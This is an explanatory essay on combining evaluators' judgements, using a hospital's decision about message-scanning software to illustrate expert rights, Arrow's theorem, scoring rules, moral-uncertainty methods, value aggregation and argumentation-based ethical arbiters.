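An expert right lets an evaluator pass or fail the software on one question, while a one-sided veto lets the evaluator only fail it. In the proof for the hospital, the specialists used only their power to pass. The safety evaluator forced the hospital to accept "safe", and the privacy evaluator forced it to accept "private".

The hospital can therefore avoid the contradiction by giving its specialists only the power to block, as the unanimity rule does. This rule always gives consistent answers on this agenda. Any evaluator can block "safe", "private", "fair" or "permissible", but nobody can force the hospital to accept them. When everyone objects to somebody else's answer, the hospital refuses the software, but it also records all three faults.

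Dietrich and List say their theorem also covers veto power when the group has to answer every question, but they mean a veto over both a proposition and its negation. An evaluator who can block both "safe" and "not safe" can settle the question either way, because the hospital has to accept one of them.

One-sided powers don't always work. Fioravanti (2024), in *Expert Classification Aggregation*, studies groups that sort objects into categories and can't leave any category empty. Suppose two managers have to assign Ana and Ben to shifts, with one person on days and the other on nights. The first manager settles whether Ana works days, and the second settles whether Ben works nights. The first wants Ana on nights and Ben on days, and the second wants the reverse. The first therefore puts Ana on nights and the second puts Ben on nights, which leaves nobody on days.

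Fioravanti proves that two-sided rights of this kind always conflict with respect for unanimity. If each manager can only insist on the placement and can't prevent it, some rules satisfy both requirements. But Fioravanti notes that one-sided rights still produce a contradiction in Sen's setting. An organisation therefore has to check which powers are safe on its own agenda. The hospital can safely grant the power to block but not the power to pass.

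### Ways to keep expert rights, and what they cost

Dietrich and List describe several situations in which a group can both keep full expert rights and respect unanimity. One is when the specialists' questions have no bearing on each other, even when combined with other questions on the agenda. For example, a hospital could safely let one person decide whether the scanning software is safe and another decide whether the canteen's prices are fair. They compare such cases to people living on separate islands and say the cases are rare.

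The hospital could avoid the contradiction by no longer asking its evaluators whether it may use the software. The remaining questions of safety, privacy and fairness are logically independent, so giving each specialist the final say on one of them can't conflict with a unanimous answer to any of them. But all three evaluators may still think that the hospital must not use the software, and the hospital would no longer be asking for the one answer on which they agree.

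Evaluators can also abstain on questions outside their own fields. One abstaining evaluator is enough to satisfy the theorem, provided that its answers are compatible with anything the other specialists might decide. If the privacy evaluator answers only "private", it can't also answer "not permissible", because the other specialists might find the software safe and fair. The evaluators then no longer unanimously reject the software, so the hospital can follow its specialists without violating the unanimity principle. But this doesn't make the decision much easier to defend, because the other two evaluators still answer that the hospital shouldn't use the software.

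Abstention also fails if someone else has an expert right over the conclusion. A hospital director with that right could refuse software that the specialists had found safe, private and fair, even if everyone had answered only their own question. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) warns that when individual experts control connected questions, deciding each question separately can produce inconsistent answers, even if the experts answer only some of the questions.

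The last escape is deference, and again one deferring evaluator is enough. If the privacy evaluator accepts its colleagues' answers on safety and fairness, it accepts all three premises and therefore the conclusion. The hospital can then adopt the privacy evaluator's whole judgement set, which matches every specialist's answer and includes everything on which the panel agrees.

The hospital can miss a non-specialist's warning if evaluators abstain or defer on questions outside their specialty. Suppose the safety evaluator is testing the software and notices that it stores copies of messages on a server abroad. The privacy evaluator has read only the contract, which forbids this, and clears the software. If the safety evaluator abstains on privacy, it never reports the copies. If it defers, it drops its objection. Even if it answers "not private", the privacy evaluator's verdict stands because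 of its expert right. The hospital could keep the expert right but require the specialist to respond in writing to any colleague's warning before ruling.

### How much a unanimous refusal should count

Sen preferred to let rights override unanimity. Lewd and Prude agree only because each has wishes about what the other reads, and a liberal society has some reason to ignore such wishes. The hospital can't dismiss its evaluators' agreement on those grounds, because a warning about a colleague's subject may be correct. Dietrich and List say that for factual questions the choice depends on whether expert rights or respect for unanimity leads to the truth more often, but they don't try to settle which does.

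The hospital can estimate the answer for its own panel by assuming that each premise is as likely to be true as false before the vote, that errors are independent, and that the two outsiders on any question are equally reliable. When each specialist rejects a different colleague's answer, each premise gets a yes from its own specialist, a yes from one outsider and a no from the other. The outsiders' votes cancel out, so each premise is as likely to be true as its specialist is to be right. If specialists are right 90% of the time, all three premises have a 73% chance of being true together, and the hospital should permit the software unless a wrong approval is at least 2.7 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If specialists are right only 70% of the time, the chance is 34%, and the unanimous refusal looks much wiser.

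Two outsiders who make the same objection deserve more attention, because if each is right 70% of the time, together they outweigh a specialist who is right less than about 84% of the time. A hospital that gives such a specialist the final say ignores useful evidence.

Dietrich and List also mention rights that give way when they conflict with a unanimous judgement. The hospital could follow its specialists' answers unless all three evaluators reject the conclusion, in which case it would record every fault that any of them found. Each evaluator who rejects the conclusion has found at least one fault, so the collective answers would fit the policy. Specialists could still block the software, and their favourable answers could be overridden only when the whole panel opposed it.

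These accuracy figures can't justify an expert right over a question of value, such as how much inequality is tolerable. The patients who bear the risk may have a stronger claim to decide that than the justice evaluator does.

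## Combining rankings and scores

Suppose the evaluators rank the hospital's three options, which are to scan all messages, only those of patients who enrol, or none, like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | all | enrolled | none |
| Privacy evaluator | none | all | enrolled |
| Justice evaluator | enrolled | none | all |

The safety evaluator favours scanning as many messages as possible. The privacy evaluator prefers no scanning, but ranks enrolment last because an enrolment list reveals which patients feel at risk. The justice evaluator ranks enrolment first because staff could recruit the patients who have the most trouble reaching a doctor. It ranks full scanning last because the software makes more mistakes with messages written in a second language.

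The safety and privacy evaluators rank "all" above "enrolled", safety and justice rank "enrolled" above "none", and privacy and justice rank "none" above "all". Whichever option the hospital chooses, two of its three evaluators rank the same alternative higher. Condorcet described such cycles in the same 1785 work as his jury theorem.

If the hospital votes on two options and then puts the winner against the remaining one, the option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the outcome. The Borda count doesn't help either, because it gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, and here every option gets three points. No rule that treats the evaluators alike and the options alike can pick a single winner. If we rename "all" as "enrolled", "enrolled" as "none" and "none" as "all", we get the same three rankings, held by different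 evaluators.

The cycle depends on the privacy evaluator ranking enrolment last because the hospital would keep a list. Three evaluators who rank three options without ties can produce a cycle only if each option is someone's last choice. If patients could switch scanning on in their own portal settings without the hospital keeping a list, the privacy evaluator might rank enrolment second, and enrolment would then beat both alternatives.

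### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. His theorem concerns rules that turn the rankings of a finite group into a collective ranking of three or more options. It assumes the following:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible profile of rankings.
- A coherent result: the collective ranking compares every pair of options, and if it puts A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it puts A at least as high as C. Ties must therefore fit together too: if A ties with B and B ties with C, A ties with C.
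- Weak Pareto: if every evaluator ranks A above B, so does the hospital.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the hospital's order of A and B depends only on how each evaluator orders A and B.

Only dictatorships meet all four conditions. A dictator, in this sense, is an evaluator whose preference between any two options always becomes the hospital's.

The full proof is longer, but a weaker version is easy to prove if we assume that the rule also treats all evaluators alike and all options alike. Every two-to-one split must then have the same effect: the majority's option wins, the minority's option wins, or the two options tie. If the majority's option wins, the hospital's ranking forms the circle described above, and if the minority's option wins, it forms the same circle in reverse.

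The remaining possibility is a tie. Suppose the justice evaluator adopts the safety evaluator's ranking. All three evaluators now prefer "all" to "enrolled", so the hospital must too. But they split two to one on "enrolled" against "none" and on "none" against "all", so the hospital must rank both of those pairs equal. It must then rank "all" and "enrolled" equal, which contradicts the unanimous preference. Arrow's theorem also shows that treating the evaluators unequally helps only if one of them gets complete control.

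### When the voters are values

Arrow was writing about people, and the reasons for his conditions can change when each ranking represents a value. The clearest example is the condition against dictatorship, which protects voters from the unfairness of having votes that never matter. Safety isn't a person, so it can't be treated unfairly in this way. If the hospital decided that privacy should always prevail, the objection would be that this neglects patients' safety.

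Universal domain is also less compelling, because the facts restrict which rankings a value can support. Nobody would expect a competent safety evaluator to rank the options by how private they are. This restriction might rule out some cycles, but not the hospital's, since each evaluator there has a sensible reason for its ranking.

Independence is the condition that economists and philosophers most often give up. Greaves and Lederman (2017), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, recommend giving it up in the related problem of comparing different people's well-being by appealing to preferences. The Borda count violates independence because the points separating two options depend on how many others are ranked between them. The drawback is that adding an option nobody wants can change the choice between the others.

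Arrow's theorem is more troubling for ideal-advisor accounts, which hold that moral facts consist in what a community of idealised advisors would prefer. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, asks whether such advisors could rank options differently and, if so, what the moral facts would be. A hospital whose evaluators disagree can say that they are imperfect guides to the right answer, but an ideal-advisor theorist can't say this of the advisors, because on this account their preferences determine the right answer. If the advisors had the hospital's three rankings and the majority settled the moral facts, each option would be morally worse than one of the others.

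### Four rules applied to the same scores

Arrow's rules use only rankings, so they can't distinguish a mild preference from a strong one. Suppose the evaluators now score each option out of 10:

| | All | Enrolled | None | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 9 | 7 | 2 | |
| Privacy | 4 | 2 | 9 | |
| Justice | 3 | 10 | 4 | |
| Sum | 16 | 19 | 15 | enrolled |
| Product | 108 | 140 | 72 | enrolled |
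| Worst score (maximin) | 3 | 2 | 2 | all |
| Privacy first (lexical priority) | 4 | 2 | 9 | none |

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst score is highest. Lexical priority means ranking the values and using a lower one only to break a tie on a higher one, as a dictionary uses second letters only to order words that share a first letter.

The scores remove the tie but leave the hospital with three different answers. Worse, some of the answers depend on the scale each evaluator uses. If the privacy evaluator marked out of 30, its scores would be 12, 6 and 27, though its opinion would be the same. The sums would become 24, 23 and 33, so a hospital that added the scores would stop scanning altogether. Maximin would move from "all" to "enrolled", whose worst score would now be 6. The products would all triple, so multiplying the scores would still favour "enrolled", and the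 privacy evaluator would still rank "none" first.

The product has a different weakness, which is that its result can depend on where an evaluator's scale starts. If the privacy evaluator's scale started one point lower, its scores would be 3, 1 and 8. The products would be 81, 70 and 64, so the hospital would scan everything. "Enrolled" would still have the highest sum, because every option's sum would drop by one point.

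### Which comparisons the rules need

In 1970 Sen, who also discovered the liberal paradox, worked out a general way to analyse these effects. We first ask what the scores really tell us, and so which changes to the numbers leave that information intact. A rule is meaningful only if those changes can't alter its choice. The table follows Sen's classification, with a row on proportions that later economists added:

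| What the scores convey | Changes that lose no information | Rules whose choice survives |
|---|---|---|
| The order of options, for each evaluator alone | any order-preserving change to one evaluator's scores | lexical priority |
| The size of gaps, for each evaluator alone | multiplying or shifting one evaluator's scores | lexical priority |
| Proportions, for each evaluator alone | multiplying one evaluator's scores | product, lexical priority |
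| Gaps that are comparable between evaluators | multiplying everyone's scores by the same number, or shifting one evaluator's | sum, lexical priority |
| Levels that are comparable between evaluators | the same order-preserving change to everyone's scores | maximin, lexical priority |
| Gaps and levels that are both comparable | multiplying or shifting everyone's scores together | sum, maximin, lexical priority |

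(The multipliers are positive, and the product also needs positive scores.)

Sen proved that Arrow's theorem still holds when each evaluator reports how much better one option is than another, but nobody can compare these differences across evaluators. Asking for scores instead of rankings therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself. The hospital also has to say how many points of safety a point of privacy is worth, or what level of each value counts as a serious failure.

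It could do this by giving the scales common reference points. For example, 0 could mean that no patient should have to accept the option, 5 that a reasonable patient might complain, and 10 that nobody would have grounds to complain. The evaluators would probably disagree about some of these judgements, but their disagreements would be about patients rather than what the scores mean.

### Adjusting the scores by formula

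Some philosophers try to make scores comparable by giving every evaluator equal influence. Leicht (2023) proposes in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness* that each moral theory should distribute the same total number of points over the options. If the hospital's evaluators each had 100 points to divide in proportion to their scores, "all" would get 94, "enrolled" 111 and "none" 95. Marking privacy out of 30 would no longer change these totals.

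But the starting point of each scale would affect the result. If the safety evaluator added 10 to all its scores, making them 19, 17 and 12, its points would be spread much more evenly, and "none" would beat "enrolled" by 109 to 108. Leicht's method needs scores of zero or more, and he allows shifting the scores of theories without a natural zero to meet this requirement, so the size of the shift can decide the result.

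Dividing each evaluator's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are, avoids this because shifting the scores doesn't change their spread. This method also picks "enrolled" at the hospital. But it has to violate independence, because the spread depends on which other options are available.

Both methods also face what Leicht describes as a tension between equal say and sensitivity to stakes. Suppose that in another decision the options hardly differ in privacy, scoring 5.0, 5.1 and 5.0. Dividing by the standard deviation would magnify this tiny difference until it counted as much as a large difference in safety. Without any adjustment, an evaluator that uses extreme numbers could dominate every decision. No formula can determine whether an evaluator gives extreme scores because the stakes are high or because it exaggerates.

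### When to use each rule

A weighted sum suits values that the hospital is willing to trade against each other at a fixed rate. Each weight sets how much a point from that evaluator counts, unlike a reliability weight, which reflects how often the evaluator is right. With safety and justice weighted at 1, the hospital picks "enrolled" until the weight on privacy passes 11/7, or about 1.6, and "none" after that. This threshold is useful because evaluators who can't agree on an exact weight may still agree that it is below 1.6.

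The main objection is that a high score on one value can make up for a terrible score on another. "Enrolled" has the highest sum, despite being the worst option for privacy, because it scores so high on justice. Weighted sums also tend to miss compromises. Suppose two evaluators score three options (10, 1), (1, 10) and (5, 5). Neither evaluator gives the third option a very low score, but no pair of weights makes it the best. With weights w and 1 − w, the first two options total 9w + 1 and 10 − 9w, and at least one of these is always 5.5 or more, while the third always totals 5.

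The balanced option has the higher product, at 25 against 10. Multiplying scores suits a hospital whose evaluators can't agree on a common unit but do have a real zero, such as a complete loss of privacy. Halving one score cancels out doubling another, so an option that does very badly on one value needs much higher scores on others to make up for it. The objection is that a single zero rules out an option however good its other scores are. This gives every evaluator a veto, and a hospital that uses the product should decide whether it wants that.

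Maximin makes most sense when low scores mark serious harm and higher scores mark things that are merely pleasant. But it ignores everything except the worst score. It ranks "all" above "enrolled" because 3 is more than 2, regardless of the seven points of justice that the hospital loses. The 3 is a justice score and the 2 is a privacy score, so the choice depends entirely on comparing levels between two evaluators. Maximin is also more attractive when the scores belong to people, because the worst-off person suffers. A privacy score can be the lowest without any patient being badly off.

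Lexical priority needs no comparisons between evaluators' scores, so it is the natural choice for strict duties, such as legal prohibitions. But it lets the smallest difference in privacy outweigh any difference in safety. If "none" scored 9.0 on privacy and "all" scored 8.9, the hospital would refuse to scan, however many emergencies it missed. A threshold works better. The hospital could rule out options that score below 4 on privacy and use the sum for the rest, in which case scanning everything wins by 16 to 15. The threshold uses only the privacy evaluator's own scale, although the sum still needs a common unit.

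### Voting by moral theories

Philosophers face a similar problem when a person isn't sure which moral theory is true. The person's credence in a theory is the probability they give it, and the credences add up to 1. William MacAskill's voting approach treats theories as voters and weights their votes by credence. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) use a version of the Borda count for theories that only rank options, and standard deviations for theories that also measure the gaps between options.

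If the theories' scores are comparable, the usual recommendation is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an option, and the expected value for an option *a* is

EC(*a*) = C₁W₁(*a*) + C₂W₂(*a*) + … + CₙWₙ(*a*),

where Cᵢ is the credence in theory i and Wᵢ(*a*) is the score that the theory gives to *a*. In Leicht's example, someone has 50% credence in a theory that judges by consequences and 50% in one that judges by duties. Telling a white lie scores 8 on consequences and 0 on duties, for an expected value of 4. Not telling it scores 5 and 10, for 7.5, so the person shouldn't lie.

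This rule is vulnerable to fanaticism, in which a very unlikely theory dominates because it assigns extreme values. Suppose the hospital is 99% sure that a point of privacy is worth the same as a point of safety or justice, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is worth a hundred times as much. The expected weight on privacy is then 0.99 + 1 = 1.99, which is above 11/7, so the hospital stops scanning.

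The calculation assumes that a point of safety or justice is worth the same on both views. If the hospital instead holds the value of privacy fixed, a point of safety or justice is worth a hundredth as much on the unlikely view as on the other. The expected weight of safety and justice is then about 0.99, and the hospital picks "enrolled". The choice between no scanning and enrolment therefore depends on which value the hospital assumes is constant across the two views, even though the views and their probabilities haven't changed.

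### The moral parliament

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, propose a method that doesn't compare scores between theories. A person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain, trade votes and propose new options before they vote. The person stipulates that the delegates believe each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins.

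The supposed lottery gives even large parties a reason to compromise. In a hospital parliament with equal parties, each would vote for its own favourite, so each option would have a one-in-three chance of being chosen. The expected scores would be 6 for safety, 5 for privacy and 5.7 for justice. None of the three options beats the lottery on every count. A fourth option might be to scan all messages on the hospital's own computers, after extra testing on second-language messages. If this scored 8, 7 and 7, every party would gain by agreeing to it. The agreement would have to be binding, because the safety delegates could otherwise go back to voting for "all" and hope the lottery picked it.

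Newberry and Ord illustrate their proposal with a diner called Kira, who divides her credence between four views about eating animals. The view she finds most credible, at 40%, recommends pork pie. Linguine with clams is the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50%. They think the parliament would plausibly settle on lentil curry, which isn't most delegates' first choice but is a dish none of them strongly opposes.

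They admit that the parliament's choices can still form a cycle, and their example has exactly the same pattern as the hospital's three rankings. If the parliament considers one narrow question at a time, it can make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than some other series. Putting all of life's choices into a single negotiation removes this problem, but nobody could carry it out.

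Some choices don't need a single winner. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss splitting charitable donations in proportion to the donor's credences, and say that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. The hospital could divide a budget for improving the software like this, but it has to either keep a given message private or share it.

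### Where the comparison with moral uncertainty fails

A credence is a degree of confidence that a theory is true. If two theories contradict each other, at most one is right, so more confidence in one means less in the other. But safety, privacy and justice may all matter at once, and evidence that privacy matters more than the hospital had thought is not evidence that safety matters less.

This affects which rules make sense. Someone who follows only their favourite moral theory ignores nothing if that theory is true, but a hospital that follows only its favourite value is certain to ignore two others. The scores also differ in meaning, because a moral theory's score takes everything about an option into account, including any harm from lost privacy, while the privacy evaluator's score covers only privacy by design.

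The hospital can still use the mathematics of voting, because Arrow's theorem doesn't depend on what the rankings represent. It can also use credences where it is uncertain, for example about the right weight on privacy. But an evaluator's share of the seats in a hospital parliament has to come from a judgement about how much the value it represents matters, not from a probability.

### Programs that vote on behalf of moral theories

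Researchers first tried these ideas on simple problems. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained programs on grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless somebody intervenes. In one version, the program could push a large man onto the track, switch the trolley towards two other people, or do nothing and let it hit X people. The utilitarian scores for these options were −1, −2 and −X, based on everyone harmed. The deontological scores were −4, −1 and 0, based only on harm the program itself caused, with pushing treated as especially bad. With five people on the track, adding the scores gives −5, −3 and −5, so switching is the natural compromise.

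One of their methods gives each theory the same number of votes to cast for or against any option, then multiplies the votes by the credence in that theory. Training led each theory to put all its votes on its favourite option, so the favourite of the theory with slightly more credence always won, and the program almost never chose the compromise. Their other method computes votes from the theories' actual scores, adjusted for spread, and with it the program chose the compromise when the credences were similar.

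The adjusted votes had a flaw of their own, because they violated independence. In a simpler version, the researchers added a "doomsday" option that neither theory would ever choose, which scored −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. The option greatly widened the spread of the utilitarian scores, which weakened utilitarianism's votes on everything else, and in many cases the program stopped switching the trolley and did nothing. A hospital that adjusted its scores in the same way could change its decision by adding an absurd option to the list.

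Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler designed a parliament of language models, with delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics that would write, revise and score answers to moral questions. They tested only the scoring. Early versions of Claude, Bard and ChatGPT saw 40 examples with scores from 0 to 1 that people had chosen for each theory, and then scored 20 new answers. The researchers added up the squared errors and compared them with those of the same models when they gave one score for all three theories:

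| | Claude | Bard | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score for all theories | 4.60 | 12.23 | 10.6 |
| A score for each theory | 2.98 | 3.39 | 3.78 |
| Reduction in error | 35.2% | 72.3% | 64.3% |

This is very weak evidence for the design, though Ouwerx and his co-authors call it strong. A model that gives one score can't match three different target scores, and the single-score models hadn't seen the 40 examples. The test answers also had mostly high target scores. Giving 0.8 to every answer under every theory would have produced an error of 3.66, lower than that of all three single-score models and of ChatGPT with separate scores. The experiment doesn't test whether bargaining between delegates improves decisions.

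Bargaining might introduce a new bias. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that after six rounds of discussion, groups of identical language models were more approving of breaking moral norms for the greater good than the same model was alone. Human groups can shift the same way, but the usual explanations for that shift didn't fit the models. If a parliament of models gave a more utilitarian answer than its delegates' starting views suggested, the hospital couldn't assume that the arguments caused the shift.

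### Finding the weights by regression

Programs can also combine people's opinions about how much each value matters. This might suit the hospital better than a parliament of theories, since patients have a strong claim to decide how to weigh their own privacy against their own safety. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, look for the consensus that is closest to everyone's views. They measure its total distance from those views by

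U = (Σ wᵢ |Rᵢ[j] − R[j]|ᵖ)^(1/p),

where Rᵢ[j] is person i's judgement of value j, R[j] is the consensus judgement, wᵢ is that person's weight, and the sum covers every person and value. The number p controls how much large disagreements count.

Suppose five patients rate the importance of privacy at 2, 2, 3, 3 and 10. With p = 1 the consensus is 3, the middle answer. With p = 2 it is 4, the average. As p grows without limit, the consensus approaches 6, halfway between the extremes, because only the largest disagreement matters. Lera-Leri and colleagues call the two ends of the range utilitarian and egalitarian. They applied the method to the European Values Study and to a survey in which residents of a Dutch municipality divided 100 points among six energy policies, and found that the consensus changes with p.

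Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, describe this as the only published method for combining whole value systems. They recommend p = 1 when many people take part and represent the population well, and a very large p when a decision matters greatly to a minority, such as replacing stairs with ramps. Values in between can partly correct for low turnout among poorer residents, though they concede that the right value is hard to find.

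Large values of p reward exaggeration, which is a serious drawback in a hospital survey. If the patient who answered 10 could answer 20, the egalitarian consensus would rise from 6 to 11, while the middle answer would stay at 3. Abia Alonso and his co-authors also warn that averaging can produce a view that nobody holds. Some people think security means gun control and others think it means owning a gun, so it may be better to treat these as separate values than to average them.

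### When the weights depend on the option

Weak Pareto seems the safest of Arrow's conditions, but Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, prove that a broad class of methods violates it once their weights depend on the context and can differ from one option to another. Every sum with fixed positive weights satisfies weak Pareto, because if each evaluator gives A a higher score than B, A must have the higher total.

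They argue that weights should sometimes vary in this way. A theory that judges by consequences deserves less weight when nobody can predict the consequences. Their example is a small robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. It can save either a stock of scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. Act utilitarianism calculates the effects of each act. Two-level utilitarianism follows established rules where it has them and calculates only where it doesn't. The initial credences are 0.6 and 0.4, and both theories prefer the left room:

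| | Left: score | Left: weight | Right: score | Right: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted average | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

The robot's computer is too weak to predict consequences well, so Szabo and Modgil multiply the credence behind any score that relies on prediction by 0.1. In the left room both theories rely on prediction, so both credences shrink equally and are still 0.6 and 0.4 once rescaled to add up to 1. In the right room, two-level utilitarianism can rely on its rule about saving lives, so only the other theory's credence is reduced. The robot therefore chooses the right room, although both theories prefer the left. With the original credences, the right room would have averaged only 1.2.

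The general theorem needs two assumptions. First, the context must be able to produce any set of positive weights for each option. Second, whenever one theory's score for A is higher than some theory's score for B, A must rank above B under some set of weights. Both ways of adjusting weights that Szabo and Modgil study meet the first assumption, and maximising expected choiceworthiness meets the second.

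They don't regard the result as a defect. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined figures. By their account, women applying to the University of California, Berkeley, were admitted at a higher rate than men in each department but at a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

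That explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify the robot's choice. The right room wins partly because act utilitarianism happens to use lower numbers. If it scored the rooms 4 and 3 instead of 1 and 0, it would still favor the left room by the same amount, but the averages would be 4 and 3 and the robot would go left. Adding a constant to one theory's scores can't change which option wins when the weights are fixed, but it can when the weights differ between options. The method therefore requires the two moral theories to have comparable levels as well as comparable gaps, which is a demanding condition.

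The hospital could run into the same problem if it trusted an evaluator less on some options than on others. Suppose the safety evaluator scores enrolment 3 and full scanning 2, and the privacy evaluator scores them 8 and 7, so both prefer enrolment. The privacy evaluator hasn't yet seen the plan for storing the enrolment list, so the hospital gives its score for enrolment a weight of only 0.2, compared with 0.8 for its score for full scanning. Enrolment then averages 4 and full scanning averages 6. The hospital would scan everyone's messages because it lacked information about the option that both evaluators preferred. It would do better to get the storage plan and ask the privacy evaluator to score enrolment again.

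## Deciding by reasons: arbiters, argumentation and discussion

An organisation can also decide by examining the reasons behind its evaluators' verdicts instead of counting or averaging the verdicts. An arbiter is a person or program that decides this way.

Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, proposed an arbiter for machines that have to make ethical choices. The machine sends its options to the arbiter. Separate programs called evidential reasoners each assess the options on one ethical feature, such as safety or privacy, and output their findings as logical statements or numbers. The arbiter applies its ethical rules to this evidence and sends the result back to the machine. The reasoners can use very different methods. For example, a simulation can predict whether a robot will hit somebody, but not whether it will restrict a person's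 free choice.

Suppose the option is to scan every message in the hospital's portal. The three reasoners report what they find, without approving or refusing anything. The safety reasoner runs the software on old messages and reports that the software catches 96% of emergencies. The justice reasoner reports that it catches 91% of emergencies in messages from second-language speakers. The privacy reasoner traces the data and reports that messages go to the vendor's computers without the patients' consent.

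The arbiter has two rules: the software must catch at least 90% of emergencies in every language group, and no message may leave the hospital without consent. The option meets the first rule but breaks the second, so the arbiter rejects it and reports which rule it broke. Dennis and Fisher leave open whether an arbiter may also ask for new options. If it may, it could request a version that runs on the hospital's own computers, and the reasoners would then assess that version.

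This design lets the hospital check the evidence and the rules separately. It can test the privacy reasoner on systems whose data flows it already knows, and it can check the arbiter's rules by model checking, which automatically searches through all of a program's possible behaviour. Dennis, Fisher and others had already used model checking on ETHAN, a program for uncrewed aircraft. They verified that ETHAN chose a plan that broke an ethical principle only when every other available plan was worse.

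The design drew on earlier machines. Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" for military robots vetoed any use of lethal force that broke a prohibition or left an obligation unmet. GenEth learned from professional ethicists how to choose between two options, and in one case study the rule it learned divided the possible comparisons into 13 regions. Dennis and Fisher had not yet built their design, and they said it solved none of the practical challenges they had listed.

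Cardoso and colleagues later built a general-purpose version, described in *Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI* (2022). BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) is a way of programming agents around what they take to be true, what they aim for and what they plan to do. The system consists of an evidential reasoner, an arbiter and an execution agent. One case study used utilitarian reasoning and the other used deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The same components worked with these two rival approaches to ethics, but the programmers still had to choose between them.

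### Which arguments stand

An arbiter with more than a few rules needs a way to handle conflicting reasons. Many researchers use formal argumentation, in the form the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. An argumentation framework is a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which.

A set of arguments is conflict-free if none of its members attacks another. It defends an argument if each of that argument's attackers is attacked by some member of the set. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible, and an admissible set that contains everything it defends is complete. The smallest complete set is the grounded extension. One finds it by accepting every argument that has no attackers, rejecting every argument that an accepted one attacks, removing the rejected arguments, and repeating these steps until nothing changes.

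Suppose the hospital has collected these arguments:

- A: The hospital should scan messages, because scanning catches emergencies.
- B: Scanning is intrusive, because messages go to the vendor.
- C: Messages are processed on the patient's device.
- D: The app sends the vendor a copy of every message.
- E: Patients never agreed to have a program read their messages.

The hospital's policy forbids software that violates privacy, however useful it is, so B and E attack A, but A doesn't attack them. C attacks B, and D attacks C.

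| Arguments raised | Arguments accepted | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | scan |
| A, B | B | don't scan, because the vendor gets the messages |
| A, B, C | A, C | scan |
| A, B, C, D | B, D | don't scan, because the vendor gets the messages |
| A, B, C, E | C, E | don't scan, because patients never agreed |

The number of evaluators who hold an argument makes no difference. If all three refuse the software because of B, C overturns all three refusals, whereas a count would still be three to nil. The hospital can also learn what to change from the reason for a refusal: the vendor has to stop collecting messages if B stands, and the hospital has to ask its patients if E does.

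This method also gives a clear answer when each evaluator objects on its own question. Two votes that the software is safe, given without reasons, don't attack the safety evaluator's argument that it isn't. Unless somebody answers the objections, all three stand and the hospital refuses the software. Each objection therefore works like a veto until somebody gives a good answer to it. The danger is that a false objection also stands until then, and the hospital may not have assigned anyone to answer it.

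Arguments can attack one another in three ways. One argument undermines another by denying one of its premises. It undercuts the other by showing that a rule the other relies on doesn't apply, for example because a patient has consented. Two arguments rebut each other if they reach opposite conclusions.

Rebuttals are the hardest attacks for this method to resolve. Without the hospital's policy, A (a reason for scanning) and E (a reason against it) would attack each other. The grounded extension would then contain neither, and there would be two preferred extensions (the largest admissible sets), one containing A and the other E. The method can't choose between them. In the table, E wins only because the hospital had already decided that privacy comes first.

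### Jiminy and the contractualist framework

Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, give each stakeholder a software representative that puts forward arguments. When the stakeholders don't all approve of the same option, an advisor weighs these arguments and settles the conflict with a ranking of values.

In their example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana where the law forbids it. The argument from the law is that the house should alert the police. The parents argue that telling them is enough, and the manufacturer argues for its customers' privacy. The teenager argues that medical use wouldn't count as illegal, but an observation that the use is recreational defeats that argument. Two preferred extensions remain, one containing the argument from the law and one containing the arguments of the parents and the manufacturer.

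Liao and colleagues rank legality first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to consumers and health. To compare sets of values, they use what they call the democratic principle, under which one set ranks at least as high as another if, for each value in the other set, it contains a value that ranks at least as high. The law's side includes legality, the highest-ranked value, so the house calls the police, although the family and the manufacturer object. Under what they call the elitist principle, the two sides tie. If responsibility and legality swapped places, the democratic principle would favour the parents, and the house wouldn't call the police.

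Liao and colleagues say they don't want a design that always puts the law above the manufacturer's image. But when legality ranks highest and the democratic principle applies, any set of arguments that appeals to legality beats any set that doesn't. They take the ranking as given and expect the authorities that certify such systems to provide it.

*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, August 2026) uses weighted arguments instead of a single ranking. It starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is permissible if it can be justified by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each argument contains one person's reason about one value and is weighted by how strongly that person thinks the act affects that value.

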